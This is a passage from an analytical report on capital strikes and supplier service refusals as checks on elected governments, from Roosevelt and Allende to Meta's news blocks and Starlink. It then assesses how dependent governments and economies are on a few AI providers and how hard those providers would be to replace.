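Of the three French cases, this one comes closest to a structural veto, because Mitterrand had a solid majority in the National Assembly and dropped a policy he had campaigned on. It is harder to show that he would have persisted if France had been less dependent on foreign lenders. On the day he took office, the finance ministry's chief forecaster warned Delors that the usual stimulus would do little to reduce unemployment.

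### Roosevelt's aides and the "strike of capital", 1937–38

By 1937 Franklin Roosevelt wanted to balance the budget while keeping the New Deal's labour and tax laws. Business particularly disliked a tax, introduced in 1936, on profits that companies kept instead of paying out to shareholders. Private investment then fell by about 40 per cent between 1937 and 1938. Industrial production dropped by about a third, and unemployment rose from 14 to 19 per cent on the usual estimates. In December 1937 Robert Jackson of the Justice Department and Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, publicly accused big business of a strike of capital against the government.

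In 1938 Congress gave business a concession by cutting the tax on retained profits to a token rate, and it soon let the tax lapse. But in April 1938 Roosevelt asked Congress for about $3 billion of new spending and loans, rather than trying to win investors back by cutting spending. In June he signed the Fair Labor Standards Act, which created a national minimum wage.

Most economists think the government itself caused the recession. Between August 1936 and May 1937 the Federal Reserve doubled the reserves that banks had to hold, which left them less to lend. From December 1936 the Treasury stopped imported gold from adding to the money supply. The government also paid war veterans a large bonus in 1936 that it did not repeat, and in 1937 it started collecting Social Security taxes. Economists still argue about which of these mattered most. The authorities reversed course in the spring of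 1938, and the economy began to recover that summer.

The tax on retained profits may have made things worse. It penalised firms for keeping money they might have invested, whereas the tax in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model exempts that money. But a firm that invests less because its taxes rose is not on strike. To show a strike, Jackson and Ickes needed evidence that companies were turning down profitable projects to put pressure on Roosevelt, and they produced little.

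### Chile, 1970–73

Salvador Allende, a socialist, won Chile's presidential election in September 1970 with just over 36 per cent of the vote. He wanted to nationalise the copper mines, the banks and large industrial firms, speed up land reform and raise wages. Congress unanimously approved nationalising copper in July 1971, but his coalition lacked the majority to pass most of his other plans.

Private firms cut investment, and foreign banks withdrew the short-term credit that Chile used to pay for imports. The economy grew quickly in 1971, then shrank in 1972 and 1973, while inflation reached several hundred per cent a year. In October 1972 a strike by truck owners halted much of the country's transport. Allende brought military officers into his cabinet but did not abandon his programme. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew him.

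We cannot tell from Chile what investors would have achieved alone, because the US government was also working against Allende. Richard Nixon had ordered the CIA to keep him from power before he took office. A US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the agency had spent about $8 million in Chile between the election and the coup. The committee also found that American aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. Loans from the Inter-American Development Bank, where Washington had great influence, fell from $46 million in 1970 to $2 million in 1972.

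Allende's own policies did a lot of damage too. His government raised wages while holding prices down, and it printed money to cover a deficit that exceeded a fifth of national income by 1973. The price of copper, Chile's main export, had also fallen. Chile would have run short of foreign currency even with friendlier investors.

### Britain, September 2022

Investors have also forced a tax-cutting government to retreat. On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new Conservative government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, including abolishing the top rate of income tax and cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax. He published no independent forecast of how the plan would affect the public finances, and the government had already promised an expensive subsidy for energy bills.

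Investors sold British government bonds and pounds. In less than a week the interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the pound briefly fell to its lowest level ever against the dollar. On 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds, and by mid-October it had bought about £19 billion of them. On 3 October Kwarteng dropped his plan to abolish the top rate, and on 14 October Truss dismissed him. His successor cancelled most of the other tax cuts three days later, and on 20 October Truss announced that she would resign.

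Much of the selling was forced, rather than a judgement on the tax cuts. British pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell, the funds had to raise cash quickly by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further. Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to this forced selling. Interest rates were also rising in most rich countries.

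This was probably not a structural veto, even though the government retreated so quickly. Truss's party had a large majority, but many of its MPs and most voters opposed the cut in the top rate of income tax. Business interests were also divided. Companies would have gained from lower corporation tax, but the investors whose selling helped defeat it were partly managing those same companies' pension funds.

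### Obama and the companies that would not invest

In the earlier cases, the pressure showed in bond or currency prices, or in a sudden fall in output. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) argue in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* that disinvestment also shaped policy under Barack Obama, although he faced no run on bonds or the currency. Obama took office in January 2009 promising to regulate banks more strictly and to tax the rich more. His party controlled both houses of Congress for his first two years, and the public was furious with the banks.

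Companies, meanwhile, had trillions of dollars that they were not investing. In November 2010, well after the recession had officially ended, 17 per cent of American workers were still unemployed or underemployed, according to Jacobin's *How Capital Strikes Yanked Barack Obama’s Presidency to the Right*, which summarises the three scholars' case. They attribute most of the initial fall in investment to market forces and do not claim that business planned the slump. They argue that business then used the fall as a bargaining chip, offering to invest again in return for concessions.

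According to Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike*, the concessions to business included leaving out or weakening parts of the 2010 financial reform, such as limits on bank size and tougher capital requirements. It also argues that the need to reassure business influenced whom Obama appointed. In the clearest threat it cites, which was about tax, the head of a technology company said that $181 billion held overseas would not come back "until there's a fair rate".

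The rival explanation is that companies didn't invest because they couldn't sell enough. After the financial crisis, households were paying off debts and spending less. A firm with idle machines has no reason to buy more of them, whatever it thinks of the president. The International Monetary Fund concluded in 2015 that weak economic activity explained most of the shortfall in business investment in rich countries since the crisis. Young and colleagues partly agree, since they describe Obama's $787 billion stimulus as too small.

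Investment mostly followed sales, as it should have if weak demand was the problem. If companies had been on strike, investment should have jumped when they got what they wanted. The $181 billion is also a poor example of disinvestment, because the company was postponing a tax bill and American firms kept much of their "overseas" money in American bonds and banks.

Officials may still have acted out of fear of losing investment, even if that fear was mistaken. The evidence for this is more suggestive. *Levers of Power*, the three scholars' later book, relies on the administration's appointments and press statements to show how much it worried about business confidence, according to a Boston Review article. But a president who talks about confidence may fear investors, agree with them, or be trying to reassure them. Obama's appointees had often worked in finance themselves, so the influence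 could have been instrumental rather than structural.

### When withholding capital bends policy

Governments were most exposed to investors when they had to borrow again within weeks. The Cartel's creditors could exert pressure by not renewing their bills when they came due, without selling anything or making a threat. This leverage can disappear if a government borrows for longer. Poincaré set up a fund to take the short-term bills off the market, but *La dette publique comme liquidité privée* (2024) finds that this disrupted the largest Paris banks, which had relied on them.

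A fixed exchange rate creates a similar deadline. Blum and Mitterrand had each promised to hold the franc at a certain value, which they could do only while they had gold or foreign currency to sell. Chile ran short of dollars for imports. Roosevelt had none of these problems, since gold was flowing into the United States, and he could respond to a collapse in investment by spending more. Britain in 2022 fits this pattern less well, because it had a floating currency and an unusually large share of long-term debt. Its pension funds urgently needed cash, and this became the government's problem because they all sold government bonds at once.

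In all the runs, many investors acted without needing to coordinate. A French saver who kept his bills while everyone else cashed theirs risked being left with francs that bought much less, so he had good reason to cash his early. With so many investors involved, no one could call off a run in return for a concession, which made it hard to stop. If an AI provider cancels a data centre, by contrast, ministers know which company to negotiate with.

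These episodes are a misleading sample because they are known for their drama. Suppose that 100 reforming governments take office, ten suffer a run, and eight of those ten retreat. A historian who studies only the ten will conclude that investors win 80 per cent of the time, although they forced only 8 per cent of all the governments to retreat. The sample can also understate investors' power, because a cautious minister who drops a reform before anyone has heard of it causes no run and is left out.

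Many reforms have survived business opposition. American employers fought the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected the right to form unions. The Boston Review article describes how car industry strikes later that decade made the law effective, because they cost the companies more than accepting it would. The banks disliked Obama's financial reform, but most of it became law, and in 2013 he raised the top rate of income tax. In Chile, even the military government that overthrew Allende kept the big copper mines state-owned.

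France eventually imposed its own capital levy in 1945, taxing both wealth and wartime gains. *Taxing Wealth Enrichment* finds that about 2.4 million households filed returns and that the total bill was roughly 12 per cent of a year's national income. Because taxpayers paid in instalments while prices rose by about 50 per cent a year, the revenue was worth only 3.2 per cent of national income.

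## What happened when a supplier refused service to a government or a country?

Disinvestment usually takes months to reach voters, through lost jobs or rising prices. A service refusal, in which a supplier stops, limits or withholds something that a government or its citizens rely on, can hurt on the first day. People can also see which company switched off its service, whereas the savers who gave up on the franc were too many to name, so the supplier risks taking the blame. But the supplier can also offer to restore the service in a negotiation.

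A supplier's refusal fails if the government can hold out until a substitute is available. If a replacement supplier needs six weeks to get started, for example, a ministry that can cope for only a week without the service may have to give in.

### Saskatchewan's doctors, 1962

In 1959 Tommy Douglas, the premier of Saskatchewan, Canada, announced a plan for universal medical insurance. The plan was the main issue in the 1960 provincial election, which his social democratic party won with a clear majority of seats. The legislature passed the law in November 1961. The doctors' professional body said its members would not co-operate with a compulsory scheme run by the government. Douglas's successor, Woodrow Lloyd, postponed the start from April to July 1962 to seek a compromise. In May the doctors decided to close their practices on the day the scheme began.

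About 90 per cent of the doctors stopped work on 1 July, though they kept an emergency service going in some hospitals. The government recruited doctors from Britain, the United States and elsewhere in Canada to staff new community clinics. On 11 July about 4,000 people rallied at the legislature in support of the doctors, a tenth of the number the organisers had hoped for. Some of the doctors were back at work by the middle of the month.

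Lord Taylor, a British doctor who had helped set up the National Health Service, mediated a settlement, which the two sides signed on 23 July. The doctors won higher fees, the right to practise outside the scheme, and more seats on the commission that ran it, while the province kept its public insurance. By 1965 most of the province's doctors favoured the scheme, and within ten years the rest of Canada had adopted the model.

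The doctors had weakened the law but failed to block it, although they controlled nearly all of the supply. The replacement doctors could not have looked after the whole province for long, but they made it easier for Lloyd to wait. But the strike left the province bitterly divided, which contributed to his party's defeat in the 1964 election, when it finished 660 votes behind the Liberals. By then public insurance was so popular that the Liberals, who had opposed it, were promising to expand it.

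### Ireland without its banks, 1970

The main Irish banks closed on 1 May 1970 because of a pay dispute with their staff and stayed shut until November. The closure is a good test of how people replace a service that almost everyone uses, but it isn't direct evidence about vetoes, because neither side was trying to change government policy.

People paid each other mainly by cheque. Nobody could pay a cheque into a bank, so people passed them on or cashed them at pubs and shops. Bank Underground's *The cheque republic* (2016) quotes a press report from the accounts department of the store chain Dunnes. The people who came there for cash ranged from a teacher with a monthly salary cheque for £45 to a cashier who needed hundreds of pounds for wage packets. Most were strangers, and the staff had to guess whose cheques were good. The Irish Times' *May 19th 1970* reports that cash was also leaving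 the country, and that by the third week employers were struggling to find enough for wages.

Economists disagree about how well this worked. According to Bank Underground, the classic study, by Antoin Murphy (1978), found no evidence that the shortage of official money had hurt retail sales. But *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) reports that Murphy found sales well below his estimate of what they would otherwise have been. Some businesses clearly suffered. One builder with ten employees said he would have been hiring 30 if the banks had been open.

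Horgan and colleagues studied an earlier strike, which closed 829 of Ireland's 836 commercial bank branches for three months in 1966. Economic growth, which had averaged 4 per cent a year since 1961, fell to 0.8 per cent that year. Electricity production dropped by 8.6 per cent in May, the first month of the strike. The economy shrank slightly in the second quarter and rebounded in the third, although the banks did not reopen until August. Horgan and colleagues suggest people may have learned to cope.

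A substitute can also get riskier the longer people use it. *Money and Credit* (2018) argues that the 1970 bank closure would have done much more harm if it had lasted much longer, because unsettled cheques kept piling up and any of them might turn out to be worthless. People presumably accepted cheques only because they expected the banks to reopen. If the banks had been leaving Ireland for good, cheques drawn on them would have been much harder to spend.

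### Venezuela's oil, 2002–03

In December 2002 Venezuela's main business and union federations called a general strike to force President Hugo Chávez to resign or hold early elections. Most of the managers and many of the workers at PDVSA, the state oil company, joined in, and tanker captains anchored their ships. Oil provided about half of the government's revenue and most of the country's export earnings. Output fell from roughly 3 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand at the lowest point, and drivers queued for hours to buy petrol.

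The government sent in troops, brought workers out of retirement and imported petrol. It also dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees, close to half the workforce. The strike collapsed in early February. The economy was about a quarter smaller in the first three months of 2003 than a year earlier, and PDVSA permanently lost much of its technical expertise. Chávez made no important concession. In May he agreed to respect the opposition's right to seek a recall referendum, which the constitution already gave it. He won that referendum in August 2004 with 59 per cent of the vote.

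Chávez had two advantages that a government in a dispute with an AI provider might lack. The state owned the wells and refineries, so he could put new people in charge of them. A government that uses a model on a foreign company's servers has no such equipment to take over. The strikers also demanded that he leave office, which gave him a strong reason to hold out, and they might have got further with a smaller demand.

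### Facebook and Google in Australia

The Australian government wanted Google and Facebook to pay publishers for news. Under its proposed code, the treasurer could designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with publishers. If the talks failed, each side would name a price and an arbitrator would choose one of the two.

In January 2021 Google told an Australian Senate committee that it would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine from the country if the proposed news media bargaining code became law as drafted. Google handled more than 90 per cent of Australian searches. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, said he did not respond to threats, and Microsoft said it was ready to invest in Bing as a replacement. By mid-February Google was signing deals with large publishers, and the government had made some technical changes to the code, such as specifying lump-sum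 payments. Google stayed, so Bing was never tested as a replacement.

Facebook did carry out its threat on 18 February, the day after the lower house passed the bill, and stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. The block also hit government pages and emergency services (Thomson Reuters, *Intellectual Property & Technology Law Noticeboard February 2021*, 2021). The government said it would move advertising for its vaccination campaign elsewhere.

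Five days later the two sides had a deal, and Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021) sets out what the government offered:

- Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider the deals it had already made with publishers.
- The treasurer would give a platform at least a month's notice before designating it.
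- A platform could pay different publishers different amounts without breaking the code's rules against discrimination.
- The two sides would have to try mediation, for up to two months, before going to arbitration.

In the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, stressed that the code was still mandatory and still ended in arbitration, and complained that Facebook had given no warning of the block. A journalist asked whether the changes meant that neither company would ever have to comply. The Senate passed the amended code the next day. Facebook, soon renamed Meta, signed deals with publishers but announced in March 2024 that it would not renew them. By then, no treasurer had designated either company.

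Facebook had weakened the law and could still avoid it by blocking news again, because the government confirmed in 2021 that the law covered a platform only to the extent that it carried news. Meta would have lost little by doing so, since by its own account news made up less than 4 per cent of what people saw in their feeds. Google, by contrast, would have given up its main Australian business by withdrawing search.

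In August 2026, Australia stopped platforms from avoiding payment by removing news. It imposed a levy of 2.5 per cent on a platform's Australian advertising revenue, which applies whether or not the platform carries news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). A platform can cancel the charge by making deals with at least eight publishers. Spending on large publishers counts against the levy at 150 per cent of its value, and spending on smaller ones at 200 per cent (Reuters, 2026, *Australia passes law to levy tech giants*).

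Paying for news now costs a platform less than refusing to. A platform with A$1 billion of advertising revenue would owe A$25 million if it refused to make deals with publishers. It could avoid that charge by spending about A$16.7 million on deals with large publishers or A$12.5 million on deals with small ones. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the charge, so a deal with one big publisher wouldn't be enough.

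The law does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). Meta's main objection was that the levy would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response (Constantin, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*, 2026). That objection did not involve withdrawing a service.

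### Meta and Google in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, which became law in June 2023, requires Google and Meta to compensate publishers for news on their platforms. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram that summer. The federal government stopped advertising on both, and ministers attacked the company for continuing the block while wildfires were forcing people from their homes. Meta kept the block in place. In 2024 the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that Canadian news outlets had lost about 85 per cent of their engagement on the two platforms and that many Canadians hadn't noticed the block. Many users may therefore not notice when a company refuses a service, at least when they still have plenty of other content.

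Google also threatened to remove Canadian news. In November 2023 it instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. The government had estimated that Google would owe C$172 million under its draft rules. The agreement runs until 2029.

At the start of December 2026 the Act was still in force, Google was still paying and Meta was still blocking news. But Meta may be close to getting an exemption. In November Politico reported that the company and the government had nearly reached a deal before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the reported terms, described in the Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would restore news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money in exchange for an exemption from the Act.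 The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss the possible deal.

All of this comes from one unnamed official. Meta's policy director in Canada has said that the trade talks would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, reads this remark as a pressure tactic. The publishers' association, however, saw "zero evidence" of a shift in Ottawa's position after meeting Miller's office in August, according to Legree (2026), in *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*. Unifor, a union that represents media workers, urges Miller to reject any deal worth less than Google's in its letter *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026).

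There is also a dispute about whether Meta has left the news business. howardalaw (2026), in *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, complains that minor outlets still post news agency stories on Meta's platforms every day, and that the regulator had left a legal challenge over this undecided for 290 days.

Parliament passed the Act and it still applies to Google, so Meta has not vetoed it. But the block has let Meta avoid paying anything for more than three years, and it has hurt the publishers the law was supposed to help. If Ottawa now grants an exemption, it will be hard to tell how much the block contributed to that decision and how much American trade pressure did.

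### Starlink near Crimea, 2022

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, became essential to Ukraine's army after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones relied on Starlink, which did not cover the waters around Crimea, so they lost their connection and washed ashore.

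Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off Starlink coverage during the attack. He later corrected this. Coverage near Crimea was already off, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He has also said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from turning the service on without the US government's approval, in which case the decision was only partly his. Press reports in 2025 described a separate order in autumn 2022 to cut coverage over parts of Kherson, the region just north of Crimea. SpaceX called the reports inaccurate.

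SpaceX refused to support one use of Starlink but kept providing the service elsewhere in Ukraine, much as Anthropic later tried to exclude particular uses in its dispute with the Pentagon. The refusal worked because Ukraine could not have obtained a substitute before the drones reached the harbour. The wider campaign continued, and Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones again at the end of October. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which made Ukraine's access less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

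### Comparing the cases

| Case | Share of supply withheld | Time to a substitute | Public blame | What the government conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan doctors, 1962 | About 90% of practices | Days, for a partial service | Divided, with a poor turnout for the doctors | Higher fees, opt-outs and seats on the commission |
| Irish banks, 1970 | Nearly all ordinary banking | Weeks, for a partial service | Unclear | Nothing, as neither side was seeking a policy change |
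| Venezuelan oil, 2002–03 | Around 90% of output at the worst point | About two months, for partial output | Divided along party lines | Nothing important |
| Google search, Australia, 2021 | None (a threat to withdraw over 90% of searches) | Bing was available but untested at that scale | Little, as search continued | Technical changes to the code |
| Facebook news, Australia, 2021 | All news on Facebook | Immediate for readers, who could visit news sites | Strong criticism of Facebook | Four amendments, including credit for existing deals |
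| Meta news, Canada, since 2023 | Nearly all news on Facebook and Instagram | Immediate for readers; publishers have only partly replaced the audience | Ministers blamed Meta, but many users did not notice | Nothing confirmed by early December 2026 |
| Google news, Canada, 2023 | None (a threat to remove news links) | Not tested | Little, as the links stayed | An exemption for C$100 million a year |
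| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Coverage for one operation | Too late for that attack; weeks for the next | Criticism of Musk, mostly a year later | The attack failed, but the campaign continued |

In six of these cases, a supplier or its staff wanted something from an elected government. None of the six governments dropped its law or left office because of the refusal, but four gave the supplier better terms, two of them after only a threat.

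Controlling most of the supply did not guarantee success. The doctors and the Venezuelan oil workers withheld far more important things than Facebook did, but they did worse than they had hoped because their governments found partial substitutes and held out. How much the supplier loses also seems to matter. The doctors were losing income and settled after 23 days, while Meta loses so little from its block that it has lasted for more than three years.

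Six cases are too few to estimate how often refusals succeed. Even if suppliers could block a policy in 40 per cent of such disputes, we would see six failures in a row about 5 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but four of them are about payments for news by the same two companies.

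## How much do economies and governments depend on a few AI providers?

Whether a government could hold out against an AI provider, as Saskatchewan did against its doctors, depends on what the government would lose and how soon it could find a replacement. It could lose investment, or the AI that businesses and its own offices use. Economists have studied the investment closely, but much less is known about how a government would cope without the models it uses.

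### Investment, much of it in imports

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the BEA's official release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI spending was growing much faster. Investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the same quarter, according to an early figure in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

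But the United States imports most of this equipment. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import, because it was made abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. That quarter may have been unusual. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) links the surge in imports to a 15 per cent duty on polysilicon products that was due to start on 4 December.

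Estimates for other periods vary a lot, partly because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen added up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their quarterly results. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, makes a similar calculation but compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. The lowest estimates are for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025* attributes the estimate in its title to Goldman Sachs's chief economist and quotes a slightly higher one from the analyst Joseph Politano.

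| Period | AI investment's contribution to US growth, net of imports | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.2 of 2.2 percentage points | Politano, in Tom's Hardware |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points (0.75 before subtracting imports) | Soto and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 of 2.1 points | Soto and colleagues |
| Second quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 36% of growth (44% before subtracting imports) | Knightley |
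| Third quarter of 2026 | About zero | Econbrowser |

The net figures are a better guide to what the country would lose if companies stopped building, because many of the cancelled orders would have gone to factories in Asia. But they measure the change in spending, not its level. Suppose AI companies spend the same amount on American goods and labour every year, equivalent to 2 per cent of GDP. That spending adds nothing to growth, but GDP would fall by 2 per cent if it stopped.

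Other industries would make up some of that loss. Home building shrank in the third quarter as data centres squeezed it out, according to Rainey, so some electricians who lost work on data centres could wire houses instead.

### Share prices and taxes

AI matters more to the stock market than to growth. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68 per cent of the S&P 500's value in October 2026. His list is broad and includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Pension funds are exposed too. A Bloomberg review of more than 70 funds found that about 44 per cent of their share investments were in technology companies, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026).

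American share prices fell sharply in the week of the November 2026 midterm elections. The same article attributes the fall to fears that newly elected Democrats would slow the building of data centres. Any explanation of a single week's prices is partly guesswork, but if this one is right, investors reacted to an election result before anyone had passed a law, as some French savers did in 1936.

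A long fall in share prices would hurt the wider economy because people spend less when they feel poorer. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, so the $33 trillion rise in their financial assets since the release of ChatGPT adds about 0.44 per cent of GDP to annual spending. He credits the whole rise to AI, which probably overstates AI's contribution. A study cited in Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* attributes about half of the growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth of all kinds, which implies a larger effect.

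This exposure gives ministers a reason to worry about investors, but AI companies can't easily use it against governments. A company that set off a crash would destroy much of its own value at a time when it may need to borrow. Technology companies had sold $296 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by 12 October, according to 凤凰网. Investors worry about an unintended crash. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* describes a spring 2026 survey of 20 market contacts, in which AI share valuations and debt-funded spending were among the main concerns, though behind geopolitics and oil.

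The effect on tax receipts is harder to measure because the US Treasury does not report how much tax it collects from AI companies or from gains on their shares. Corporate income tax from all industries made up less than a tenth of federal revenue in 2025. A change in the law that year lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment when they buy it, so cancelling a data centre might raise tax receipts at first. Some state governments are more exposed. California's Legislative Analyst's Office said in November 2025 that enthusiasm for AI was lifting the state's income tax receipts through share prices and technology workers' pay.

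### Many firms use AI, mostly lightly

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Surveys of people give higher numbers. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of American workers were using generative AI by August 2025. The two measures are hard to compare because a survey of firms counts a bakery and a bank equally, and a survey of workers may count someone who asked a chatbot one question.

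Neither measure shows how much losing the tools would hurt a firm. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. Soto and colleagues also conclude that use remains shallow even where many firms report it. They compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that productivity trends in all three groups had stayed fairly steady. If AI had already transformed the most exposed industries, their productivity should have grown faster than that of the others.

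Losing AI for a month would probably do little visible damage to national output today, but it could seriously harm particular firms. Payroll software adds almost nothing to a company's growth, but if it stops working on Thursday, the company can't pay its staff on Friday. Aggregate statistics may not show this kind of dependence until a service fails.

### What governments run on commercial systems

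Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) argue in *Infrastructural Capture* that the US government now relies on private companies' systems for core functions, including communications, data storage, identity verification and logistics. They describe a loop in which outsourcing makes agencies dependent, dependence gives the companies political influence, and the companies use that influence to win more outsourcing. They contrast these companies with the oil companies and the United Fruit Company, which had great influence over Washington but never ran its administrative systems.

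Governments' use of cloud computing is partial evidence that they depend on a few AI providers. The CIA has used Amazon's cloud for classified work since 2014, and in 2022 the Pentagon split a contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of services for much of a day, including the website of Britain's tax authority.

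Governments started using commercial AI models more recently. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reviewed 11 US agencies and found that their listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, an assistant that helps staff summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, a low price that helps get officials used to the products.

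The number of ways an agency uses AI is a poor measure of whether it could stop using it. The British government's Humphrey tools, for example, analyse responses to public consultations and take minutes of meetings. In 2025 they used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and officials paid for them through existing cloud contracts so that they could switch when a better model appeared. Späth and Molinero Junior show that private systems are deeply embedded in the American state, but they do not show how long agencies would need to replace them.

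### How concentrated the suppliers are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it.

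| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, on one platform | 19% (one firm) | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

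For the AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share, about 86 per cent. That share alone would put the index at nearly 7,400.

The figure for models probably overstates how competitive that market is for most customers. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, so its users can easily switch between them. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of its traffic in July 2026, a share they are unlikely to have in hospitals or ministries. The cloud figure covers all cloud computing, not just AI.

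A refusal at the most concentrated layers would also take longest to hurt anyone. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, and data centres could keep using their existing chips for years. If a developer switched off a model, its customers would notice within minutes but could turn to other developers. Customers would also notice a cloud company's refusal at once, but they might need months to move elsewhere.

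### Market share is a poor guide to irreplaceability

A company can have a large market share and still be easy to replace if its rivals have spare capacity. If a provider with 19 per cent of the market left, the others would have to do about 23 per cent more work to serve its customers. If a provider with 60 per cent left, they would have to do 150 per cent more, which they could hardly manage while chips are scarce. But an intelligence agency may be unable to replace a provider with even 2 per cent of the market if no other provider's model is cleared for the agency's secret networks.

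*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that competing models may share a cloud provider or chip supplier. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic got the computing power they needed through partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A ministry that buys two models as a precaution would lose both if they ran on the same cloud and that cloud failed.

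Open-weight models offer the best protection against a developer's refusal, because the developer can't switch off a copy that someone else is running. By December 2026 the best of them, most of which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at about three months. For many government tasks this lag hardly matters. An agency often runs a model it approved a year ago, so the newest open-weight model may be better than the one it lost access to.

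However, a government that rules out Chinese models for security reasons has weaker options, and any agency still needs computers to run its copy of a model. Marciniak (2026) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that open-weight models and rented computing help new firms enter the market, but that those firms still depend on advanced chips and large clouds.

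Many customers already use more than one model. In a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent said their companies used five or more. But companies often use different models for different jobs, so one with five models may have no replacement ready for any of them. Menlo Ventures, another investor, found the same year that only 11 per cent of its respondents had changed provider in the previous 12 months, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its surveys. Customers switch cloud providers even less often. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent did so each year, which it blamed partly on fees and technical obstacles.

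### What takes time when a model is replaced

Developers can redirect requests to a different model in an afternoon, but testing whether the new model does the job takes longer. Instructions written to suit one model may not work with another, or the new model may format its answers in a way that breaks the software around it. A benefits agency would have to run thousands of old claims through the new model, compare its decisions with those of experienced staff, and check whether it makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

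The agency also needs permission to use a substitute. American agencies normally use cloud services that have passed a federal security review called FedRAMP, which has often taken a year or more. An agency can skip most of that wait if the substitute has already passed. Under the European Union's AI Act, a public body that uses AI to decide who gets benefits must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. If it switched models, it would have to check whether that assessment still holds.

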